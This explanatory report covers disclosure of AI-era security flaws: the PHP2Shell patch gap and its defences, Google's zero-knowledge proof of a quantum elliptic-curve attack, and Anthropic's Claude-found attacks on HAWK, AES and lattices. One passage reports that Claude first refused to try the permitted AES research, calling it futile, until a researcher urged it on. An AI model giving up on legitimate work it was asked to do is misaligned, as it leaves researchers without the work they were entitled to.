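| About 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake; copies survive its deletion |
| About 23:00 | Protective advice for a few critical infrastructure providers may have leaked |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon records the first of several further attempts |
| 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
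| 07:41 | The security firm Chainguard publishes software containing the fix, six hours early |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes |

Amazon discovered the attempt of 17 October only when it searched its old records after the release. It suspects a malicious actor, because the request came through an anonymising network, but it does not know how that person learned of the flaws or whether the attack would have worked on a real website. All the known leaks happened later, but the attacker may have heard from an insider rather than found the flaws independently, so the attempt cannot count as another rediscovery. Either way, someone outside the embargo knew of the flaws at least four days before users could protect themselves.

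Chainguard's mistake let attackers study the repaired code before most users could install it. But Fastly had already seen the first scanning tool and the first exploit kit, so the mistake did not start the attacks.

### Why the danger rises on release day

Before a patch comes out, attackers have to search a very large program for the flaw. The patch shows them where to look, as Anand's half-hour exploit for React demonstrated in May. Releasing a patch can therefore make the users who are slowest to install it less safe during the patch gap.

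Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement. It saw tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions. Even on the most cautious reading, the hourly rate rose more than tenfold after the announcement. Some of the traffic was probably harmless. Of about 250,000 requests that Fastly stored from tools named after the flaws, around a third were labelled as defensive checks.

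New working demonstrations of the PHP flaws appeared within hours of the patch, and attackers used them against Amazon's decoys almost immediately. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said that most attackers used to wait for somebody to publish such a demonstration. With AI to analyse a patch, they may need only hours or minutes, according to DonanımHaber's *PHP açıklarına yönelik saldırıların günler önce başladığı ortaya çıktı*. Techzine's *Citrix and Cisco attacks discovered via Amazon honeypot* reported that in 2025 attackers used flaws in Citrix and Cisco equipment even before either company had published a warning.

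Installing a patch takes far longer. A month after the DNS patch of 2008, a quarter of the servers that Faber monitored were still vulnerable. PHP was in a worse position, since nearly 73% of installations ran versions that the project no longer supported. The team made an exception and published minimal fixes for three of these versions, 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. It released them only as source code, which administrators have to build into a working program. About 7.7% of PHP sites still ran version 5, whose support ended in 2018. A week after the release, Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* described countless systems as unpatched and cited a count of more than five million internet addresses running PHP.

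Despite this, few attackers seem to have got in. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* found only a handful of confirmed break-ins after three weeks, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. The security firm Sophos reported a successful attack on a customer but withdrew the report, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*.

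Lee called the episode the defenders' most significant victory so far in the age of AI, while some of ITPro's experts thought the threat was overblown. The small number of break-ins fits both views. Attackers usually had to know the exact version of PHP on a server and get past a protection that shuffles the contents of memory, and many of the published exploits were unreliable. These obstacles probably limited the break-ins as much as the preparation did. In July, researchers had used the same OpenAI model to find a pair of WordPress flaws that were easier to exploit, and Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) reported that attackers were planting lasting backdoors on vulnerable servers. PHP users may still discover old break-ins, and VulnCheck has built an exploit that gets past the memory protection on several versions.

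### Protecting services before they can patch

**Advance notice to hosting and network companies** protects the most people for each person told about the flaws. OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes how the French hosting company fixed 5,000 servers hosting more than six million websites. Its customers, some of them presumably small clinics or town councils, had to do nothing. OVHcloud offers fifteen versions of PHP and wrote its own fixes for the eight that had no official one. A hospital that runs its own server gets no such help, and neither does anyone whose supplier was not given advance notice. A volunteer-run source of PHP packages, for instance, had no updates ready on release day, and Help Net Security passed on advice that users of that source get PHP elsewhere.

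A web application firewall can protect a vulnerable server without changing it, by inspecting each request to a website and blocking those that resemble a known attack. Cloudflare turned on rules against PHP2Shell, which it called temporary, for free and paying customers at least nine hours before the release. This gave banks and hospitals behind its network some protection before a patch existed. But attackers altered their requests to evade the rules, as DonanımHaber's *Cloudflare, PHP açıklarına karşı koruma sağladı* reported. Fastly pointed out that these attacks contained no fixed piece of text for a filter to recognise. A filter also can check only the traffic that passes through it.

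**Disconnecting a system** is more reliable, but it interrupts the service the system provides. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to consider taking offline anything they could not fix at once. CERT-EU, which handles computer emergencies for the EU's institutions, suggested cutting vulnerable applications off from public networks, so that staff could in principle keep using them internally. Many organisations had already disconnected systems before the patch was available. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. So did Dutch and French government sites, European hospital websites, parts of Wikipedia, and FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The Japanese bank MUFG suspended some online services, according to *Cloudflare détecte des millions de tentatives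 d'exploitation*. Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the website that carried its advice.

These were mostly public websites, and a hospital can treat patients without one. Disconnecting the system that holds test results, or the one a power company uses to balance its network, would be much harder. Organisations also can't disconnect systems often, and in November PHP fixed 18 more flaws, some of which the project considered as dangerous as the October pair (Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*).

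**Official orders and lists** help managers justify an interruption. CISA and the NSA issued alerts on the day of the release. Six days later CISA added both flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which helps overloaded administrators see which repairs are urgent. American federal civilian agencies must fix listed flaws by a set date and obey any emergency directives CISA issues, but for private hospitals and banks these deadlines and directives are only advice. CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has used it, so a hospital that had waited for the listing would have spent six days exposed to millions of attempts.

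**Manual fallback** limits the damage when all other protections fail or when the operator has shut its systems down. Hospital staff can write on paper, as some did during WannaCry, and a bank can serve customers at its branches. In December 2015, after hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, crews restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. But manual work is slow, and it requires staff who have practised it and equipment that still has hand-operated switches. It also doesn't stop an attacker from stealing data.

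The release date determines how many people are at work when the patch gap opens. PHP chose a Wednesday at 14:00 UTC, which was 10 a.m. in New York, 4 p.m. in Paris, 11 p.m. in Tokyo and 1 a.m. on Thursday in Sydney. No single time suits everyone. Avoiding weekends and holidays is easier, but the deadline has to be movable, because a 90-day deadline that starts on 26 September ends on Christmas Day. A well-chosen date no longer helps after a leak. Root.cz's *Připravte se na kritickou aktualizaci PHP* (2026) noted that PHP had reserved the right to release early if details got out or attacks began.

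### Why banks and power companies patch slowly

A bank's systems exchange messages with card networks, other banks and payment processors, and a small change to one system can stop payments in another. In an article on OpenAI's comparison of the PHP flaws with a possible break in encryption, The Free Press Journal noted that banks must test a fix with their payment processors before attackers can use the flaw.

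The PHP patch shows why this testing is necessary. OVHcloud warned developers that a program that runs out of memory now stops immediately, without running the clean-up code it used to run. If a bank relied on such code to cancel a half-finished transfer, the security fix could leave its accounts wrong. OVHcloud tested its own fixes and had two people review them before installing them.

Industrial operators have even less freedom to update quickly. The computers that control a power station may run for months between planned shutdowns, and restarting one at the wrong time can cause the kind of blackout the update was meant to prevent. The manufacturer may have certified the equipment only with particular software versions, so the operator has to wait for it to approve an update. Medical scanners have similar constraints. The realistic protection for such systems on release day is to have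 kept them off the internet already. The break-ins through Palo Alto firewalls happened where owners had left management pages exposed to the internet.

Organisations may still be unsure whether they are safe after updating. Christiaan Beek of the security firm Rapid7 told ITPro that many teams struggled most with confirming that they were safe, because version numbers were unreliable and outside scans both missed vulnerable systems and flagged safe ones. Patching also does not cancel a password an attacker has already copied. Lowenstein Sandler advised organisations to work out which passwords and keys had been at risk and to consider replacing them.

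### Whether operators should hear before the public

The best argument for telling banks, hospitals and power companies about flaws early is that they patch slowly. If they need three weeks to test a fix and attackers need three hours to exploit the flaw, only a head start can give them time to patch before attacks begin. CERT/CC's policy already allows its staff to warn operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI has proposed a wider system in which maintainers, AI developers, security companies and governments prepare protective measures together before publication.

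Early warnings to operators are hard to keep secret because there are so many operators. If each insider had a 0.1% chance of leaking, a secret shared with 1,000 of them would have a 37% chance of being kept. The PHP embargo reached far fewer organisations, but one finder still published a video by mistake, and a company that had received the patch released it early. Advice to infrastructure providers may also have leaked. Any such leak came three hours after the video, so it may have added little, but the advice was the kind of early warning that operators want.

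Technical details are also of little use to an operator such as a hospital, which cannot rewrite PHP and, until a patch exists, can only filter its traffic or disconnect its systems. It makes more sense to give the working patch early to the few companies that many operators depend on, such as payment processors, hosting companies and makers of control systems, because they can do most of the testing for everyone else. However, this favours the customers of large suppliers and leaves small firms outside this group exposed for longer.

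Everyone else can get a warning without the details. PHP's public notice gave the date, time and severity, enough for administrators to find the affected servers, cancel other work and have staff ready. Because of the leak, the notice came only about eighteen hours before the patch. A week's notice would have let a bank book testing time with its payment processor, but it would also have given attackers a week to start looking for the flaws.

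Governments can give more general warnings even earlier. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, American officials met bank leaders. Such a meeting reveals no flaw, so a leak from it would not help an attacker, and it can persuade executives to pay for faster testing before they need it. Smaller operators seldom get such invitations. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity models to help organisations with few resources protect essential services. The models may help a rural hospital find its copies of PHP, but the hospital still needs someone to install the update and check that its scanners work afterwards.

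## Showing that a discovery exists without revealing it

Hospitals and banks are more likely to pay for urgent repairs if they have evidence of the danger, but that evidence can also help attackers. Kaminsky faced this dilemma with the DNS flaw in 2008. Cryptographers have partly solved this problem with hash commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. An older solution is to show the discovery in confidence to experts, who announce only their verdict.

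### Hash commitments

In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, and he gave the solution two years later. Readers could check that the letters matched, so they knew he had already had the law in 1676. A hash commitment serves the same purpose using a hash function, a public calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a different one. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to an unknown file, or make two files that share a string.

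Suppose a locksmith discovers how to open a popular lock with a hairpin. On 1 March she writes a page of instructions, runs it through the hash function and publishes only the resulting string. On 1 June, after the manufacturer has replaced the locks, she publishes the page. Anyone can then run the page through the same function, and a match with the March string shows that she had written that exact page by 1 March. The page must be hard to guess. If it contained only the lock's name, a thief could hash the name of every lock on the market until one matched. Adding a long string of random characters to the page before hashing it prevents this.

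Anthropic used this method when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of documents about flaws in software including web browsers, a smartphone lock screen and encryption libraries. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

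The hashes could prove only that Anthropic had certain files in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Outsiders can check a file's contents only after Anthropic reveals them, which is too late for a manager who has to set a repair budget now. The method mainly lets outsiders hold the discoverer to account afterwards.

Published hashes give a fair picture of someone's discoveries only if that person eventually reveals what every hash stands for. Someone could publish a hundred hashes and later reveal only the ten findings that turned out well. Anthropic guards against this in the Glasswing ledger by never removing a hash, though in June VulnCheck counted ten findings that were past the 90-day deadline and still unrevealed.

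### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna has a red pen and a green pen that are otherwise identical, and her colour-blind friend Ben doubts that they differ. Ben shows her the pens, holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the pens were the same colour, she would be right only half the time, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers in a row, Ben can be confident that the pens differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

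Newer proofs need no live questioner and can show that a computer program produced a particular output. In *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone who enters 2 and 3 can publish the answer, 5, with a proof that the program produced it. Anyone can check the proof without being able to tell whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

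### Google's attack on elliptic curves

On 31 March 2026, Google's quantum computing group, Quantum AI, used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that needs fewer computing resources. Craig Gidney, a member of the group, had found the main improvement about nine months earlier. He had published similar results before, but this time he met objections. Gidney (2026) recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the worry was that some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their encryption before a quantum computer could break it. The proof was a compromise, meant to let defenders know what resources an attack would need without showing attackers how to carry it out.

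Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, stated how many qubits and Toffoli gates an attack would need. A qubit is the quantum version of a bit. Physical qubits are so error-prone that a machine has to combine hundreds of physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. A Toffoli gate is an operation that flips one qubit if two others are set. It takes a lot of resources to perform reliably, so the number of these gates largely determines how long an attack takes.

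One version of the attack on secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use, needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, while the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Either would fit on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, compared with an earlier estimate of about nine million. At 15 microseconds per gate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. Half of the calculation is the same for every victim, so an attacker could do it in advance and finish the rest in about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to forge the payer's signature and redirect the money in time. No existing quantum computer is nearly large enough to do this.

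Babbush and colleagues withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations. They argued that defenders need to know the total resources an attack requires, because people who overestimate them may put off replacing their encryption. They also feared that an alarming estimate without evidence could damage the confidence on which the value of cryptocurrencies depends. They justified the secrecy by pointing to the longer embargoes that CERT/CC allows when a fix requires changing a standard.

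In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote that Google had "engaged with the U.S. government", but did not say what officials advised. Some cryptocurrency specialists also knew beforehand, since Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation and Dan Boneh, a cryptographer at Stanford, were among the paper's nine authors. Babbush and Neven urged other research groups to disclose their results in the same way.

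### What Google proved

The proof covers a single step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve. A full attack repeats this step 28 times and looks up one of the points in a table each time. If one addition takes T Toffoli gates, the whole attack takes

(T + 3 × 2¹⁶) × 28

The proof limits T to 2.1 million for the faster circuit, which gives a total of about 64 million. For the circuit with fewer qubits, the limit is 2.7 million and the total is about 81 million. Both totals are within the published claims.

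Google wrote a program that runs the secret circuit on 9,024 test inputs, checks every answer, and counts the qubits and gates. The proof shows that some circuit passed. If that circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1% of all possible inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most

(1 − 0.01)⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰

which is negligible. An error rate of 1% is acceptable because it would make the attack fail at most one time in a hundred.

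Ben's free choice of when to swap the pens prevented Anna from cheating. If Google had chosen the test inputs, it could have picked ones that a faulty circuit would pass. The program therefore uses the Fiat-Shamir method, which derives the inputs from the circuit with a function similar to a hash. Any change to the circuit produces different tests, so a cheat would have to try an enormous number of faulty circuits before one passed.

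The program also published a hash of the circuit. A reader commenting on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* thought the hash was all Google had disclosed. He objected that a hash of something nobody has seen adds nothing to what people know, but withdrew the objection after Gidney and another reader explained that the proof shows the hash belongs to a circuit that has passed the tests.

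The proof assumes that the function that generates the tests behaves as if it were random, and that the software that turns a program's run into a proof is sound. The last stage of the proof also relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge it, as Babbush and colleagues pointed out. The proof doesn't cover the hardware, so the figures of 500,000 physical qubits and nine minutes are engineering estimates, which assume, for example, that one physical operation in a thousand goes wrong.

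The checking program also had to be correct, but Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits found mistakes in it that let a specially prepared input perform operations that it didn't count. On 17 April his firm published a forged proof for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's original software accepted it. The input actually used nearly six million Toffoli gates and broke a basic rule of quantum computing, so no quantum computer could have run it. Google corrected the program, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

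Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs shift the need for trust rather than remove it, in this case from quantum physicists to programmers and cryptographers. Ryan could find the mistakes only because Google had published the checking program and good instructions for using it. If Google had kept the program secret as well, nobody outside the company could have told a sound proof from a forged one.

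### Two months of secrecy

The consulting firm Symbolic Software (2026) considered the result significant regardless of when one expects quantum computers to arrive. The secrecy was less well received. Aaronson, who had heard about the result early, said he had never seen a new mathematical result announced this way. He doubted the secrecy would help for long, because other groups now knew that a smaller circuit existed. It reminded him of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needs and did not publish the answer. The security specialists he most respected rejected the comparison, telling him that decades of experience favoured publication and that users of vulnerable systems perhaps needed a fright.

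On 1 June André Schrottenloher, of the French research institute Inria, published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), which fully describes circuits of nearly the same size. The table combines figures from PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) with a later claim by the company WarpSpeed, reported by Quantum Zeitgeist. Multiplying the number of qubits by the number of gates gives a rough measure of the total resources a circuit needs.

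| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.70 million | 3.17 billion |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.10 million | 2.99 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.39 million | 2.85 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.86 million | 2.70 billion |
| WarpSpeed (company's claim) | 1,205 | 0.99 million | 1.20 billion |

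WarpSpeed, which said that AI had helped find its circuit, published a zero-knowledge proof rather than asking others to take its word. By then, the best entry in a public competition had reached 1.49 billion, half the figure for Google's better circuit.

Schrottenloher had worked from Google's own publications. Multiplication takes the most computation in a point addition, and in October 2025 Gidney's group had published a more efficient way to multiply, in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Gidney wrote that the group knew anyone could combine the two and had not expected the secret to last the year.

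He also gave reasons why the method would fail even without such a clue. Announcing a secret solution draws attention, and quantum computing is such a small field that the number of people working on the problem could easily grow a hundredfold. People who know that a solution exists also don't have to wonder whether to look for one. And criminals and governments learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. He concluded that "we should just publish openly".

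The dates partly support his argument about the hint. Nobody published a comparable circuit in the five months after the multiplication paper appeared, but Schrottenloher published one within two months of the announcement. One case isn't enough to separate the effect of the hint from ordinary progress. But there was a similar case in 2017, when researchers announced an attack on encryption keys made by Infineon chips and held back the details. According to a reader of Aaronson's blog, somebody else reconstructed the attack within a week.

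Google's own deadline for moving to post-quantum cryptography is 2029, so its secret lasted for only a small part of the transition it was meant to cover. Losing the secret early did little harm because nobody has a quantum computer that could run the circuits. If the attack had worked on ordinary computers, criminals could have used it as soon as anyone rebuilt it.

### What withholding costs defenders

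Google could withhold the circuit without hindering the repair, because users have to replace elliptic curves with post-quantum cryptography whatever the circuit looks like. In ordinary software, maintainers need to see a bug to fix it, so a zero-knowledge proof can at most persuade other people to prepare. Earlier researchers had shown that such proofs were possible for software flaws but, according to Babbush and colleagues, had tried them only on flaws that were already public.

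Secrecy also slows independent checking. Ryan wrote that without the circuit he could not judge whether Google was right to hide it. Physicists could test the published totals against the proof from the first day, but they could not study the circuit for errors or improve on it until June. Trail of Bits argued that a proof can show that a repair is important but cannot replace eventually publishing the details, which defenders use in their work.

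### Confidential review

Experts who see the whole discovery can judge matters that no proof covers, such as whether the assumptions about hardware are realistic or whether a bug would matter in practice. The three specialists whom Kaminsky briefed in 2008 played this role. Similarly, in April 2026, Anthropic had contractors review 198 reports of flaws it could not describe publicly. Carlini and colleagues published only how often the contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings, which was exactly in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%.

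A manager can understand such a verdict more easily than a zero-knowledge proof but cannot check it. Anthropic had also chosen and paid the reviewers, who agreed with Claude's severity ratings much more often than maintainers have since. Reviewers chosen by an outside body would be more independent, but they would still have to know the secret and might leak it, as happened with the DNS flaw.

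## Anthropic's attacks on encryption schemes, and how they were disclosed

In 2026 Anthropic used Claude models to look for weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, and the models found several. Anthropic published its main attacks in full after showing them privately to the designers or to other experts, whereas Google had kept its quantum circuit secret and published only a proof that it worked. None of Anthropic's attacks endangered a system in use. But in December, American officials announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography that people already rely on, and nobody has published those discoveries.

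### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme that its designers hoped would become a standard. NIST had asked in 2022 for more signature schemes that could resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review, but nobody had deployed it yet.

HAWK's public and private keys are two descriptions of the same lattice, which is a regular grid of points. Each description is a basis, a set of arrows that can be added and subtracted to reach every point of the grid. A good basis has short arrows roughly at right angles, while a bad one has long arrows that point in nearly the same direction. A user takes a simple grid, publishes a bad basis for it as the public key, and keeps a good one as the private key. To forge the user's signature, an attacker has to get from the bad basis to a good one. The standard method, lattice reduction, shortens the arrows a block at a time. The computation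 required grows exponentially with the block size, so halving the block size roughly halves the exponent.

According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found a faster attack on HAWK by identifying an unusual symmetry in its lattice, a way of moving the grid onto itself. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would allow a faster attack if it could be found efficiently, but they did not know whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a challenge for attackers, the expected number of operations needed to recover a private key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack is still impractical at the sizes meant for real use. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction.

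The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published research and mathematical software. One copy rejected the central idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The Anthropic researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas.

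Matthew Green, the cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, observed that the attack made more thorough use of tools everyone in the field knew and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Others with a good model could therefore expect to make progress on the same scheme. By 17 July another researcher, Luo, had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find a separate, weaker attack on HAWK.

Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about its own attack in June. On 28 July it published the paper with working code and informed NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day, after confirming that the attack roughly halved the block size, according to The Hacker News (2026). HAWK had no users, so withdrawing it fully solved the problem, and the weeks of confidentiality only gave the designers time to check the result. If banks had been using HAWK, Luo's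 attack would have been a sign that the embargo might not last.

### Seven rounds of AES

The second July result concerned the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001. AES encrypts data once two parties share a key, and it is used almost everywhere. The AES-128 version scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Cryptanalysts usually attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. They could already attack seven rounds in theory, and Mythos Preview made one of those attacks faster.

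It was a "meet-in-the-middle" attack, which saves time by storing intermediate calculations in an enormous table and looking them up later. At one stage of the earlier attack, the attacker had to try 256 possible values and look each of them up. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint, which it named the "Möbius Bridge", that is the same for all 256 values, so one look-up is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but with some further improvements the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the old one, depending on how one measures the running time. This also cost about $100,000.

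Nobody could carry out the attack, because the attacker would first have to get the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. At a trillion messages a second, that would take more than a trillion years. The attacker would then need 2⁸⁹ cipher operations. Green considered the result a small advance on work from 2013, and was unsure whether the speed-up was real, since it exists only as a calculation.

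As his doubt suggests, results of this kind can be hard to verify. Mythos Preview found the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. They were not cryptographers, and the team spent several hundred hours learning enough to check the model's claims and write the paper. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic expects that checking will soon delay cryptography research, as it already delays software repair.

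Getting the model to look for the attack took little skill. At first Claude refused to try, saying that AES was the most-studied cipher in existence and nothing easy remained. A researcher told it that models give up too soon and that the aim was to find something new. During the three days before the main idea appeared, the researcher sent three more substantive messages, all encouraging Claude or telling it not to switch to an easier target.

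Anthropic also outlined some attacks that it had not finished checking. One recovers the key of a 13-round version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. This does not endanger users of the full cipher, which has 24 rounds. The company then asked how researchers should react if a model broke a system that people depend on, a question it could not answer alone.

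### The lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA is for digital signatures.

A typical lattice scheme hides its secret behind a public table of numbers and some small errors. If the numbers in the table are independent of one another, the lattice is "unstructured". A table with 512 rows and 512 columns then contains 262,144 independent numbers, which makes calculations slow. The smallest version of ML-KEM instead builds its table from four square blocks, each with 256 rows. Within a block, each row after the first is the row above it shifted by one place, with the last number moved to the front and its sign reversed. The first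 rows of the four blocks, which contain 1,024 numbers in total, therefore determine the whole table, and calculations are much faster. But an attacker might be able to exploit the pattern in this "structured" lattice.

Anthropic's algorithm works only on structured lattices and needs a large quantum computer. The company found no new attack for ordinary computers. Cryptographers were surprised by how the algorithm's running time grows as the blocks get larger. The best earlier attacks take exponential time, while the new one takes "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows far more slowly once the blocks are large enough.

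An invented example shows why such an algorithm can still be useless in practice. Suppose that, for blocks of size n, the two attacks take this many steps:

old attack: 2ⁿ

new attack: 2 to the power (log₂ n)⁴

For n = 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. The two are equally fast at n = 65,536, and the new one is faster only for larger n. At n = 2²⁰, or about a million, the old attack takes about 2 to the power of a million steps, and the new one takes 2 to the power of 160,000.

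The real algorithm has a similar drawback, because at the key sizes in use it needs far more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves much too slow to be practical. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. Larger keys of the same design are no more vulnerable to the new algorithm, which gains its advantage only when the blocks themselves grow. The strongest version of ML-KEM has sixteen blocks instead of four, but each still has 256 rows.

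The result still matters for the long term. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic called it "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future". The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. IT-Administrator reported that researchers had also recently found slightly faster ways to attack structured lattices with ordinary computers, by building on an unrelated mathematical result from OpenAI.

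Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reported that Anthropic published a version of the main claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This makes an error in the mathematics unlikely. But a person still has to decide whether the theorem describes the encryption that people use. Knodel made the same point about formal proofs in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026).

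### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

Anthropic showed its lattice results to several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and sent drafts to the American government. Some of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions. CIRG's website appeared on 29 November, and the group published its assessment the next day, at the same time as the papers.

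CIRG concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards and advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. Its reason, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, was that a delay would prolong the use of older systems "that can be broken with far fewer quantum resources". CIRG also recommended the highest security level each application can support. It asked NIST to standardise schemes based on a wider range of mathematical problems, even if those schemes are less efficient.

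This verdict was interim, since CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon and cannot say whether the improvements will ever matter in practice. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT was less worried, saying the attack mattered only in a world with "quantum computers larger than the Earth". He wanted AI companies to keep attacking encryption with their best models, because surviving such attacks is the only reason to trust a scheme.

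For that to work, the companies also have to publish their failures. CIRG asked them to disclose which systems they had attacked, which had withstood the attacks and how much effort they had spent. If a company reports only its successes, outsiders can't tell whether its silence about RSA means that its attacks failed, that it never tried, or that it is keeping something secret. In late November, many people assumed the last of these.

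### Ten days of rumour

Word of the lattice results began to spread among specialists after a workshop at MIT in mid-November. The public learned of them in fragments.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November | Anthropic shows its results to several cryptographers |
| 26 November | *Nature* publishes a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough |
| 27 November | Scott Aaronson writes of a coming "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" that will not endanger systems in use |
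| 29 November | Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posts a link to CIRG's new website |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the papers and CIRG publishes its assessment |

Weis's link led to a page that listed eminent cryptographers and said a statement was coming, but not what it would be about. He then explained that CIRG was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not an announcement. Reuters soon reported, citing three unnamed people, that Anthropic did plan an announcement. By then a rumour was circulating that an AI company had broken RSA, or the encryption that protects online banking. Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, names Elon Musk among those who fuelled it. A 23 November paper describing a more efficient quantum attack on RSA may have made the rumour more believable.

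It was wrong, since the lattice papers have no bearing on RSA. Aaronson had told his readers that systems in use were safe. But he could not explain why, so readers had to decide whether to believe him, much as network operators had to decide in 2008 whether to trust Kaminsky.

The harm caused by the episode is hard to measure. Experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused needless panic online and in boardrooms, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Hours before the papers came out, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing from Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received an advance copy, decided to tell the public himself that the results did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. Afterwards he asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear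 cycle" and left people like him to reassure the public.

His complaint is fair. Once the speculation had started, Anthropic could have confirmed, without helping attackers, that it would publish theoretical work on lattices on Monday and that the work did not affect RSA, elliptic curves or any system in use. The PHP project's notice in October similarly gave the date and severity of the flaws without describing them.

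### Was the review worth the delay?

Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, objected that there was little reason for the delay. There was nothing to patch, and no attacker had the quantum computer that the algorithm requires.

Claims to have broken lattice-based encryption are often wrong, and a false one can do harm, so there is a case for reviewing them before disclosure. In 2024 a researcher named Chen announced an efficient quantum attack on lattice problems. One step treated a quantum wave function as periodic when it was not, so the attack did not work. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) praised the reviewers for finding the error so quickly and warned users not to delay adopting the new standards.

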